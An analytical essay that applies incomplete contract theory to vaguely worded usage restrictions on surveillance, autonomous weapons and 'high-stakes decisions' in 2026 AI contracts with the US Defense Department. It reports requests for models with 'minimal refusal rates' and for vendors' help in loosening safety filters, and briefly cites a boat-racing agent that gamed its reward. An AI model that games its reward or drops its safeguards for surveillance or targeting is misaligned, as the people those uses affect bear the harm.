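# Vague Safety Clauses in Contracts Between AI Labs and Governments: What Incomplete Contract Theory Predicts

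## The contracts and the disputed clauses

AI companies usually sell their models to governments and private customers with usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses. In agreements with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), the restrictions that caused trouble in 2026 concern surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons, and decisions that a person ought to make. Where the parties wrote such restrictions down, they often used loose words such as "high-stakes", "unconstrained", and "appropriate". Economists have studied agreements with gaps for about forty years, and their theory predicts who fills the gaps and on what terms. Applying the theory starts with the contracts' wording, only part of which is public.

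### Four agreements and a memo

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to four American developers: Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, which the Pentagon did not promise to spend. HigherGov, a database of government awards, dates OpenAI's award to June 2025 and lists its potential value at just under $2 million, compared with the Pentagon's figure of $200 million.

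The contracts were closer to joint projects than to software licences. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The four companies were to build prototypes for the same broad purpose, to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to brief the Pentagon on where their models were heading and what risks the next ones might carry, and to run simulated scenarios with its staff. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and plans.

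At this stage the companies' own usage policies set the limits, at least as the companies described the deals. OpenAI said publicly in 2025 that every use under its pilot had to fit its usage policies, and Anthropic cited its "strict usage policies" when it announced its own award. Each company writes its own usage policy and can change it. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the government in March 2026, Anthropic maintained that its policy had always ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes as weapons able to identify and fire on targets.

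On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a memo on AI strategy ordering that any Department contract for AI services include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, or by early July. This language, also worded "all lawful purposes", lets the customer do whatever the law does not forbid. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reads the order in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) as requiring the removal of every vendor restriction that goes beyond the law. She also points to the memo's instruction to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Such a constraint could be a sentence in a contract or a refusal trained into the model.

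Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions, and after an ultimatum Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that a federal judge threw out one version of the label in August 2026 and an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September. The other three companies signed follow-up deals for the Pentagon's classified networks, including OpenAI on February 27 and Google on April 27. On May 1 the Department announced a further round of deals "for lawful operational use". PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* reported that the round included seven companies, while DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported eight.

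The rule may spread beyond the military. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a contractor's "discretionary policies". On October 1 it issued an AI acquisition policy that incorporates some public comments and that buyers can use before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

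### What the clauses contain

OpenAI is the only one of the four to have published contract language for the classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), posted on February 28, includes an extract that lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or "assume other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under that same law, regulation, or policy.

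The condition matters more than the phrase "high-stakes" because it limits the prohibition to decisions for which some existing rule already requires a human's approval. Where no such rule exists, the clause has no effect, however high the stakes. OpenAI's list of "red lines" in the same post has no such condition. It rules out "high-stakes automated decisions" in general and gives social credit systems as the example. Someone who read only the red lines would expect a wider prohibition than the published clause contains.

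On surveillance, the February extract requires the Department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other listed authorities. It also excludes "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but qualifies this with "as consistent with these authorities". The last sentence bars using the system for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws allow it.

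The parties cited these authorities without dates, except for Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, which they cited in its version of January 25, 2023. OpenAI says the contract holds the Department to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, even if the government later loosens them. Tillipman, who also wrote *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* for Washington Technology, found limited support for that in the published extract. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), an analysis on the website of the AI company Answer.AI, goes further and concludes that "lawful purposes" follows the law as it changes.

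Three days after signing, following public criticism, OpenAI and the Department added two sentences on surveillance. Under the first, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons or nationals. In the second, the Department accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". As Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained, the earlier text had mentioned only "private information", which left out location records, browsing histories and financial data that anyone can buy from a data broker. The omission mattered because analysing such purchases with AI "actually isn't illegal", as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had pointed out in an interview quoted by The Decoder.

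In its account of the talks, OpenAI also reported an assurance that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. The two sentences that the company quoted as the new contract language do not include this assurance.

Google's wording is known only through a leak. The Information, a technology news site, described the classified agreement in April 2026, and other outlets relayed its report. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported that Google amended its existing contract to allow "any lawful government purpose". In the passage that PYMNTS reproduced, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" two things, "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons (including target selection)", with the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight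 and control". Shopifreaks' *Google signs classified Pentagon deal allowing “any lawful” use of its AI* (2026) reported that Google also has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quoted Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, calling the restrictions "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The verbs partly support Turner's view, since "is not intended for" describes a purpose and "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment.

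| Agreement | Weapons | Surveillance | High-stakes decisions | Status of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: limits it sought in 2026 | No fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance of Americans | None known | Limits public through Anthropic's own statements; 2025 contract papers released with redactions |
| OpenAI, February 27, 2026 | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" listed authorities | None that need a human's approval under the same authorities | Extract public; rest unpublished or redacted |
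| OpenAI, March 2, 2026 amendment | No change published | No intentional domestic surveillance; purchased data expressly covered | No change published | Extract public |
| Google, April 2026 | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons, target selection included, without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance (the oversight qualifier may apply here too) | None reported | Leaked; the agreement itself is classified |
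| xAI, 2026 | None known | None known | None known | Unpublished |

The table omits "critical decision-making" because no known clause contains the phrase, although it sounds like contract language. OpenAI's published term is "high-stakes decisions". The 2025 papers, as quoted by The Intercept, refer to military decision making as something the prototypes are meant to improve. According to summaries of Google's agreement, Google may not veto decision-making. Both uses widen what the government can do. Much of the released paper is blacked out, so the phrase could still turn up in a contract. Until it does, "critical" is best taken as an example of the kind of word at issue, not as a term that the Pentagon and a company agreed.

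There is also a factual dispute over whether OpenAI agreed to one clause. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a version of OpenAI's contract that provides for "Mission Models", which are model versions for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version of the contract. OpenAI says that the Department proposed the language, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the executed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the version it reported on was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The February 27 version has the same heading, but all the text under it is redacted. It seems safe to conclude that the Department asked for such models. Both parties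 now deny that OpenAI ever agreed to supply them, but the question is unresolved.

### Which kind of contract, and what a breach would bring

A company's options for responding to a forbidden use depend partly on the type of contract. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook with standard clauses and procedures for settling disputes. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software under the FAR, the starting point is the vendor's usual terms, including its usage policy. Tillipman writes in Washington Technology that contractors limit what the government does with their products all the time.

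The 2025 awards are instead Other Transaction (OT) agreements, a flexible type of contract that is exempt from most federal procurement rules and that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. Almost every term in an OT is negotiable, so a company can negotiate for restrictions and the Department can negotiate to remove them. OpenAI did not name the type of contract when it announced the February deal. But the released documents show that the deal updated the 2025 prototype agreement, and Google also amended its existing contract, so both are probably OTs.

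Suppose a company learns that an agency has used its model for something the contract prohibits. Under an ordinary FAR contract, the company can object and file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, but it must typically keep performing until the dispute is resolved. If it wins, the remedy is usually money, awarded months or years after the use. The Act does not apply to an OT, so the company relies on whatever dispute procedure it negotiated, which may be better than the standard one or may provide almost no recourse. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published its dispute clause.

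The other remedy is to end the contract. OpenAI maintains that it could terminate if the government broke the terms. Tillipman objects that termination is a poor way to police particular uses, because the company would have to withdraw the whole service and would do so only after the breach. The government has broader rights under the FAR. It can terminate for convenience, meaning without alleging any fault by the supplier, and it can order changes unilaterally. In an OT, these rights also depend on what the parties wrote.

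Sometimes the developer does not hold the relevant contract. Claude reached the military's classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the defence software company Palantir. Palantir is an integrator, a firm that combines other companies' products into a system and sells it to the government. Any limits on Claude inside Maven may be set by a commercial agreement between Anthropic and Palantir, with its own remedies, while a separate contract governs what Palantir owes the Pentagon. Anthropic's own $200 million prototype agreement would not necessarily determine how soldiers use Claude.

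### Terms from contract theory

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify, in terms a court could enforce, what each party must do in every situation. OpenAI's amended surveillance clause is an example. In a hypothetical case based on a concern of Tillipman's, an analyst asks the model to summarise 500 intercepted messages from a foreign target, and the summary includes personal details about 12 Americans. The clause rules out intentional or deliberate surveillance, but no published text defines "domestic surveillance" or settles whether a by-product like this counts. It is also unsettled whether somebody must delete the names or tell OpenAI. A longer contract could cover this case but not every case, and practically every real contract is incomplete to some degree.

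Vague wording also leaves gaps in a contract. A vague term has some clear cases and some borderline ones. "High-stakes decisions" clearly includes ordering an air strike and clearly excludes scheduling dental appointments, but ranking 200 possible targets, from which an officer then picks five, could go either way. No amount of extra information about the ranking would settle it. OpenAI's clause reduces the problem by referring to decisions that already need a human's approval, but some of the rules it refers to are also vague. Pentagon weapons policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes.

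An ambiguous term, by contrast, has two or more distinct meanings. Google's clause is grammatically ambiguous. "Without appropriate human oversight and control" may qualify only autonomous weapons, in which case domestic mass surveillance is ruled out altogether. Or it may qualify both, in which case mass surveillance is acceptable with such oversight and control. The parties could remove this ambiguity by moving a comma or splitting the sentence in two, but "appropriate" would still be vague under either reading.

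The last distinction is between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is observable if the parties themselves can see it, and verifiable if one of them could prove it to a court or another outsider. Whether the NSA has an account with OpenAI is verifiable, since a customer record would show it. Whether an analyst "intentionally" used the system to watch Americans is harder to verify. OpenAI's engineers with security clearance might read the queries and have little doubt, and the analyst's commander might privately agree. But a judge would need proof of purpose, which would have to come from classified records that the government can ask the court to exclude on national security grounds. OpenAI says its set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. In economists' terms, OpenAI is claiming that it can observe a breach, and a company that can only observe a breach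 needs some way other than a court to act on it.

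## Why the parties leave the wording vague

OpenAI and the Department used the phrase "other high-stakes decisions" and tied it to whatever approval rules already exist. They could instead have attached a schedule to the contract naming perhaps twenty decisions, from approving an air strike to revoking a security clearance, and stating whether a person must sign off on each. Economists have several explanations for a choice like this, with different implications. The parties probably agree on what the phrase means if they were only saving lawyers' time, but they do not if they were covering up a disagreement.

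*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects most of these explanations for a different purpose. It compares a contract to a reward function, the scoring rule that developers use to train some AI systems, which also tends to leave out cases its designers cared about. In one of its examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the point-scoring targets without ever finishing the race. The paper treats the AI as the party receiving instructions, whereas in a Pentagon contract the AI is the product and the incomplete instructions bind a company and a government department.

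### Foresight and drafting cost

The oldest explanation is that nobody can foresee every case, and writing down even the foreseen ones costs money. Suppose that adding one forbidden use to a list costs a company 1 and prevents a loss of 20 if the case comes up. The entry pays for itself only if the case is more than 5% likely, since 5% of 20 is 1. A use with a 30% chance of happening is therefore worth listing, because the expected saving is 6, but one with a 2% chance is not, because the expected saving is only 0.4.

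The unlikely uses still add up. If there are 40 of them, each with a 1% chance of happening and a loss of 20 if it does, the expected loss is 40 × 0.01 × 20 = 8. Listing them all would cost 40, but one vague sentence costs 1 to write and is worth including if it stops at least one in eight of those uses. Careful parties might therefore write a short exact list followed by a vague phrase.

Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, traced two kinds of gap in contracts to the cost of writing them. A contract is rigid if its obligations vary too little with circumstances, and it leaves discretion if it describes the required behaviour in too little detail. A ban on fully autonomous weapons that applies equally in peacetime and during a missile attack would be rigid, while the phrase "high-stakes decisions" leaves discretion. The clause also saves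 drafting by relying on the Department's existing approval rules. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argued that the cost of examining the other side's proposals matters as much as the cost of writing one's own.

Drafting costs may keep a contract vague even when lawyers' bills are trivial beside a $200 million ceiling. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) presents a model in which one party pays to write distinctions between actions into the contract, and pays again later to prove which action the other party took. Splitting a broad category of actions in two sharpens the incentives, but the gain shrinks with the cube of the category's width, while the drafting cost shrinks only with the square. For a category one tenth as wide, the gain is a thousandth as large and the cost a hundredth. At some point another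 split costs more than it gains, however cheap drafting is. The model's upper limit on the number of categories does not depend on how much money is at stake, so a billion-dollar contract can be as vague as a small one.

Drafting costs can explain why OpenAI's contract contains a vague phrase, but they don't explain as well why the published extract has so few specifics next to it. Some uses are neither remote nor hard to describe. Google's agreement, for example, mentions target selection by name. And when critics attacked OpenAI's surveillance wording, the parties agreed on two more sentences within three days. They may have overlooked purchased data in a hurried negotiation, although US agencies had been buying such data for years. But the sentences were clearly easy to write, so any difficulty before the signing was probably in getting the other side to accept them.

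### Verification cost

Parties who spend less on drafting a contract may spend more on litigating it. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, call these front-end and back-end costs, and treat the choice between exact and vague terms as a way to shift costs between the two. They compare a promise to deliver a widget weighing ten pounds with a promise to deliver one of "merchantable quality". Under the first promise, a court only has to decide whose evidence about the weight to believe. Under the second, it must first decide what counts as evidence of quality, and weight may be one of several signs, which Scott and Triantis call proxies. Parties who write a vague term leave the choice of proxies to a judge instead of making it themselves in an exact term.

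The proxies for "high-stakes" might be the number of lives at risk, whether anyone can reverse the decision, or the rank of the officer who normally makes it. If the parties leave the choice to a judge, the judge can choose knowing what actually happened, and the parties pay for this only if they end up in a dispute.

Many economists had expected parties to avoid vague terms. Oliver Hart, a founder of incomplete contract theory, gave his own book as an example. Anyone can read it and judge its quality, but neither he nor his publisher could prove that quality to a court, so his royalties depended on sales. Scott and Triantis replied that vague terms are common. In a database of 24,965 contracts, 53% contained a "reasonable" term and 17% a "best efforts" term. They argued that courts can handle such terms because a civil court only has to decide which side's evidence is more convincing, and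 rules about who must prove what keep the expense down.

In Gennaioli and Ponzetto's model, from *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, the best contract contains vague clauses even when judges are biased and litigants are opportunistic. Each dispute also adds to precedent, so later parties can write more complete contracts.

All of this assumes that a court might hear the case, which is doubtful on a classified network because the evidence is secret and the unpublished dispute clause may give the company little recourse. A dispute that the parties must keep secret also adds nothing to precedent. In the earlier example, the vague sentence had to stop one in eight of the unlikely uses to be worth writing. If a court would stop half of the uses that came before it, but only one in twenty did, the sentence would stop 2.5% of the unlikely uses and save 0.2, at a cost of 1.

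Scott and Triantis expect parties to replace exact terms with vague ones as litigation gets cheaper. By the same reasoning, if litigation over classified work is close to impossible, parties should write exact terms, with proxies that even an outsider with little access could check. Corrao and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which enforcement costs alone lead to fully detailed contracts. The public parts of OpenAI's agreement are not nearly that detailed.

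The explanation could still hold if the parties never expected to go to court. As Scott and Triantis point out, parties who settle or renegotiate avoid the cost of proof. A vague phrase would then give each side something to argue from in private talks, and its value to OpenAI would depend on the company's bargaining position at the time.

### Strategic ambiguity

Parties sometimes leave out terms that they could easily write and prove. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, explained this as good design. When no court can verify some part of performance, such as quality, a contract that fixes everything else leaves the other party no way to reward good quality or punish bad. Leaving something verifiable open gives that party a way to do so.

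Suppose a seller earns 4 on each unit, and good quality costs the seller 150 in total. If the contract fixes the order at 60 units, the seller earns 240 whatever the quality, so it has no reason to spend the 150. If the contract leaves the quantity open, the buyer can order 100 units when quality is good and 20 when it is bad. The seller then earns 400 − 150 = 250 with good quality and 80 with bad quality, so the open contract works better because it gives the seller a reason to provide good quality.

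In the Pentagon agreements, it is hard to verify whether the Department respects the purpose of the restriction. By Bernheim and Whinston's reasoning, OpenAI should want discretion over other matters, such as how strictly its filters work or how quickly it supplies new models, so that it can respond to bad faith. A vague usage restriction instead gives discretion to the Department, whose good faith is in doubt. Google's agreement appears to be even worse for the supplier, because Google must reportedly help adjust its filters when the government asks. Strategic ambiguity of this kind could explain why a company's own duties are vague, but not why it would accept vague limits on its customer.

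Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue in *More Is Less* (2024) that a contract term about one situation can make it harder to agree about another, and this reason could apply to the limits themselves. In an example adapted from theirs, a buyer always wants a basic product and sometimes needs an extra part. The part is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 6 in one situation, and is worth 14 and costs 10 in another. A court can recognise that one of these two situations has occurred, but cannot tell which. In a third situation, which no court can identify, the part is worth 50 and costs 40.

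If the contract does not mention the part, and both sides think an even split is fair, they settle on a price of 45 in the third situation without a quarrel. Now suppose the contract sets a price of 10 for the two recognisable situations. When the third comes up, the seller recalls the situation in which that price brought a profit of 4, adds half of the extra 6 in gains, and feels entitled to 47. The buyer recalls the situation in which the seller only broke even, adds the same 3, and arrives at 43. Their claims are now 4 apart, and writing a different price into the contract would not narrow the gap. A party that feels cheated performs grudgingly, so the quarrel does harm even after they settle.

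A list of forbidden decisions could have the same effect. If the contract named air strikes and detentions, the Department might argue that cutting off a veteran's benefits was allowed, since the parties knew how to forbid things when they wanted to. OpenAI might argue that cutting off benefits was just as serious as the listed cases. The February surveillance language had a similar problem, because it mentioned only "private information" and so could be read as allowing the use of purchased data.

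However, the result holds only under conditions that the Pentagon deals may not meet. Leaving terms out works best when the two sides already have similar ideas of what is fair. If their ideas are far apart, an extra term can hardly make the quarrel worse, and Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart find that the parties should write down whatever they can. The Department and the AI companies disagreed in public about who should set the limits, which suggests that their contracts should include more terms, though the comparison is loose because the model is about dividing money.

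Parties may also avoid proposing exact terms because a proposal reveals private information. A buyer who suggests a low penalty for breach makes the seller wonder whether the buyer expects to break the contract. The Department would likewise reveal its plans to OpenAI by asking to exempt target ranking from the "high-stakes" clause. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, has the lawyer ask whether a vague term would bring a strategic advantage, then whether an exact term would reveal confidential information or send a bad signal, then whether the other side could find a way around an exact rule, and only then consider drafting cost.

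A company has a decent reason to want general words, because a customer can get around any list of banned uses by doing something similar that is not on it. When exact rules can be evaded this way, Thomas advises using a vague term with exact examples. The March amendment to OpenAI's contract follows this pattern, since it broadly bars intentional domestic surveillance and names purchased data as an example. No published text gives examples of a "high-stakes decision".

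### Announcing agreement where there is none

The last explanation assumes that the parties know they disagree. Each wants to sign a deal that it can present to its audience as a win. Hegseth's memo required the Department's negotiators to obtain "any lawful use" terms, while OpenAI had employees and customers who expected limits. A vague phrase like "high-stakes decisions" lets each side describe the deal in the way its audience wants to hear.

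A company can easily expect to lose less by leaving a difficult borderline case unresolved than by insisting on an answer. Suppose the deal is worth 100 to the company, and insisting has a 50% chance of ending the talks. Insisting then costs 50 in expectation. If the case has only a 10% chance of arising, and losing the argument at that point would cost 30, leaving the question open costs 3 in expectation. Raising the case would make sense only if the company thought it far more likely or far more damaging.

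This calculation leaves out the people whom the restriction protects. If the Department uses a model to make decisions about people who never hear of it, the loss may fall on neither signatory. Scott and Triantis are confident that businesses will choose a sensible mix of vague and exact terms because each side's lawyer has one client with fairly clear interests. In legislatures, they argue, collective decisions and divided loyalties interfere with that choice. A government department and a company under public criticism are somewhere between the two.

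OpenAI's announcement supports this explanation because it describes a wider red line than the clause OpenAI signed. The clause only repeats approval rules that already bind the Department, so the Department gave up almost nothing by accepting it. A simpler explanation is that someone at OpenAI summarised the clause too loosely, but the discrepancy concerns the same point on which the Department had refused to give way to Anthropic.

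### The Maskin–Tirole objection

Explanations based on contracting costs treat vagueness as forced on the parties, on the grounds that they cannot make a contract about a case they cannot describe in advance or prove afterwards. In 1999 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that the parties can contract without describing the case, as long as they can foresee what the possible outcomes would be worth to them and will know, when the time comes, which of those values is the true one. They can then sign a contract that sets up a game of recorded statements, often called a message game, and a court only has to check who stated what.

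Maskin and Tirole built on a game that John Moore and Rafael Repullo devised in 1988. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, tested a version of it in an experiment. In their illustration, a seller's good is worth 200 to the buyer. Both know this, but neither could prove it. Suppose, to complete the example, that the contract sets the price at half the value the buyer announces and each fine at 250.

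1. The buyer announces a value. An honest buyer announces 200 and expects to pay 100. A dishonest one might announce 100, hoping to pay 50.
2. The seller either accepts the announcement, in which case they trade at that price, or challenges it.
3. After a challenge the buyer immediately pays the fine of 250 and receives a counter-offer a little above the announced value, here 105. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets the 105 and the buyer's fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade, and the seller pays a fine of 250 too.

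At the last step, a buyer who lied can get a good worth 200 for 105, and so gains 95 by accepting. If the good were really worth 100, the buyer would lose 5 by accepting and would refuse. The seller can predict this, and challenges only lies, because challenging a lie brings in 355 while challenging an honest buyer costs 250. The buyer can predict that too, and tells the truth, because honesty brings a gain of 100 and lying a loss of 155. Nobody pays a fine, and the seller has a reason to make a good product because the price rises with its value.

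If such games work, the Department and OpenAI could have used one. After a disputed use, the Department would announce how serious the decision had been, OpenAI's cleared engineers could challenge the announcement, and the fines would give both sides a reason to tell the truth. No one would have to define "high-stakes" in advance or reveal secrets to a judge. But contracts like this hardly exist, and Maskin himself called their absence an unresolved question.

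Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the parties may renegotiate. After a refused counter-offer, the rules of the game forbid trade, even though the good is still worth 200 to the buyer and both would gain from a sale. Real parties would be tempted to ignore the contract and strike a new bargain, and once they expect to do so, the threat of no trade is no longer credible. In Hart and Moore's model, the parties cannot stop themselves from renegotiating and do not know in advance which of many possible goods they will need. As the number of possible goods grows, even the best contract does little better than no contract.

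In 2012, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors found a different weakness, which is that even a tiny amount of doubt about the value can undo truth-telling. The game requires each side to know the true value and to know that the other knows it. Suppose instead that each gets a very slightly unreliable signal. A seller who saw a high value and expects the buyer to be honest will take a low announcement to mean that the buyer's signal was low. The buyer might then honestly refuse the counter-offer and leave the seller with a fine. The seller therefore hesitates to challenge the announcement, which gives the buyer a reason to lie. In a later laboratory test, *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues found that truth-telling failed in a substantial number of cases even when both sides knew the value perfectly,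 so doubt is not the whole problem.

Fehr and colleagues' experiment suggests other problems with the message game. Sellers chose how much effort to put into a good, and each then played the game with a buyer. Theory predicted complete honesty and high effort, but buyers typically understated the good's value by a small amount. Sellers seldom challenged these small lies, and when they did, buyers refused the counter-offer 80% of the time, which left both sides paying large fines. Given the choice, most pairs opted out of the game.

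Refusing costs the buyer money, and random mistakes would not produce so many refusals, so Fehr and colleagues conclude that buyers were taking revenge for the challenge. Participants had answered a questionnaire two weeks earlier about how inclined they were to repay unkindness, and buyers with a strong inclination told more small lies. A formula in the online appendix to the 2021 version shows how little spite is enough to make the game fail. With the fines and prices assumed above, if a buyer announces 180 for a good worth 200 and receives a counter-offer of 185, refusing costs the buyer 15 and the seller 685. Any buyer willing to give up about 2 cents to take a dollar from the seller will refuse. A seller who expects a refusal will challenge only if willing to give up 94 cents for every dollar the buyer loses.

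Smaller fines did not fix this. Only 34.5% of announcements were truthful, buyers still refused 65% of the counter-offers that followed small understatements, and pairs kept the game in 36% of cases when they could leave it. In the published article, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), Fehr and colleagues report high rates of honesty in a redesigned game that gives the seller a grievance exactly when a challenge is due. The idea may still work, but the design has to take more account of resentment than Maskin and Tirole's argument did.

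Buyers in the laboratory experiments could retaliate only by refusing an offer. The Department can retaliate much more strongly, as it did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for declining to sign. A company that challenged a mild stretching of "high-stakes" would have to weigh the risk of similar treatment, and a fine written into the contract would not remove that risk. I think this explains the absence of message games from defence contracts better than any difficulty in designing them.

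### What would count for and against each explanation

If drafting cost is the main cause, the wording should become more exact as new cases turn up, with little dispute. The March amendment did make the wording more exact, but it took public criticism to bring that about. It would be evidence against this explanation if the Department refused to add a case that both sides had already discussed and could describe in a sentence.

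The verification account predicts vague wording in contracts that give the company a real hearing, before a judge or an arbitrator with security clearance, and exact wording in contracts that don't. OpenAI's and Google's dispute clauses, if made public, would settle much of the question. A vague restriction alongside a weak dispute clause would be evidence against the verification account. If strategic ambiguity is the reason for the vague wording, the companies should have kept their own freedom to respond to bad faith, but Google, at least, seems to have given that up.

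If OpenAI and the Department left "high-stakes" vague to hide a disagreement, they should be reluctant to answer difficult questions about it in writing, and their answers should differ. One such question is whether an officer who picks five targets from a model's ranking of 200 has made the decision. Matching written answers would be strong evidence that the phrase has a shared meaning. Based on what is public so far, the gap between OpenAI's red line and its clause makes a hidden disagreement the most likely explanation for the vague wording, with the effort of drafting playing a smaller part.

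## How a vague prohibition is interpreted, and by whom

When a model ranks 200 targets and an officer picks five, whether the officer has made the decision depends on how one reads a clause in OpenAI's contract. In practice it also depends on who reads the clause, since the Department's lawyers will usually interpret it long before any judge sees it.

### Three readings of the "high-stakes" clause

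The extract that OpenAI published bars the Department from using the system to "assume" certain "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker". The sentence ties that approval to the same law, regulation or Department policy that it mentions for autonomous weapons. The clause has at least three possible readings.

On the broad reading, which is how OpenAI describes the clause in public, the system may not make any high-stakes decision on its own. In September 2026, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines, including the one on "high-stakes automated decisions".

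On the existing-rules reading, the clause covers only decisions that some law, regulation or policy already reserves for a person.

The recommendation reading depends on the verb "assume". To assume a decision is to take it over, so under this reading the system may gather facts, rank options and recommend one, provided that a person gives the final approval. A lawyer could combine this reading with either of the other two, which differ only in which decisions the clause covers.

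The grammar favours the existing-rules reading. There is no comma before "that require", so the words from there on narrow the phrase, just as "dogs that bite" covers fewer animals than "dogs". Jeremy Howard and Luke Versweyveld go further in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* They read the sentence as a constraint followed by a carve-out that cancels it, adding nothing significant to "all lawful purposes". That is a little too strong, because the clause would still give OpenAI a contractual complaint, and possibly a ground for termination, if the Department broke its own approval rules.

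The readings lead to different answers in four cases. The last column shows only whether the system has "assumed" the decision, on the premise that the clause covers it.

| Use | Broad reading | Existing-rules reading | Recommendation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking strike targets | Forbidden if the ranking in effect settles whom the military attacks | Allowed while an operator selects the targets | Allowed |
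| Flagging people for investigation | Forbidden if a flag opens an investigation automatically | Probably allowed | Allowed if an investigator decides whether to open a case |
| Revoking security clearances | Forbidden | Forbidden under current rules | The system may prepare the case, but a person must revoke |
| Automatic response to a cyberattack | Forbidden if the response has serious effects | Allowed unless an approval rule covers that response | Forbidden, because the system acts without asking |

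The clause works best for security clearances. President Clinton's 1995 Executive Order 12968 lets people who lose a clearance learn who made the decision and appeal in writing to a panel of at least three members. These rules are written for human decision-makers, so even the existing-rules reading prevents software from revoking a clearance alone. But if an AI system reads 10,000 files and drafts 300 revocations, and an official signs them all at one a minute, the recommendation reading treats the official as having made 300 decisions.

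No equally clear rule governs flagging people for investigation. Someone who is flagged may lose a job or face months of questioning, but no general rule seems to require a human to approve each name before software adds it to a list of leads. Suppose the Department built a "social credit" system and used the scores only to choose whom to investigate. Under the existing-rules reading, the prohibition would cover the scoring only if some rule already required a human to approve it.

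How the clause applies to a system responding to a cyberattack depends on the response. The system might block a hostile address, disconnect a base hospital's network, or disable a server in another country. Blocking an address is routine automation. Disconnecting the hospital could lead to deaths, so the broad reading would forbid it, but the existing-rules reading would allow it unless local procedures required someone's approval. Disabling a foreign server probably needs approval from senior officials, but the government classifies much of its policy on such operations. An outsider therefore cannot determine the clause's scope even from its full text.

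### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Ranking strike targets is the hardest of the four cases because the main policy on the subject is itself vague. The contract cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it that way. It permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review when the military need is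 urgent.

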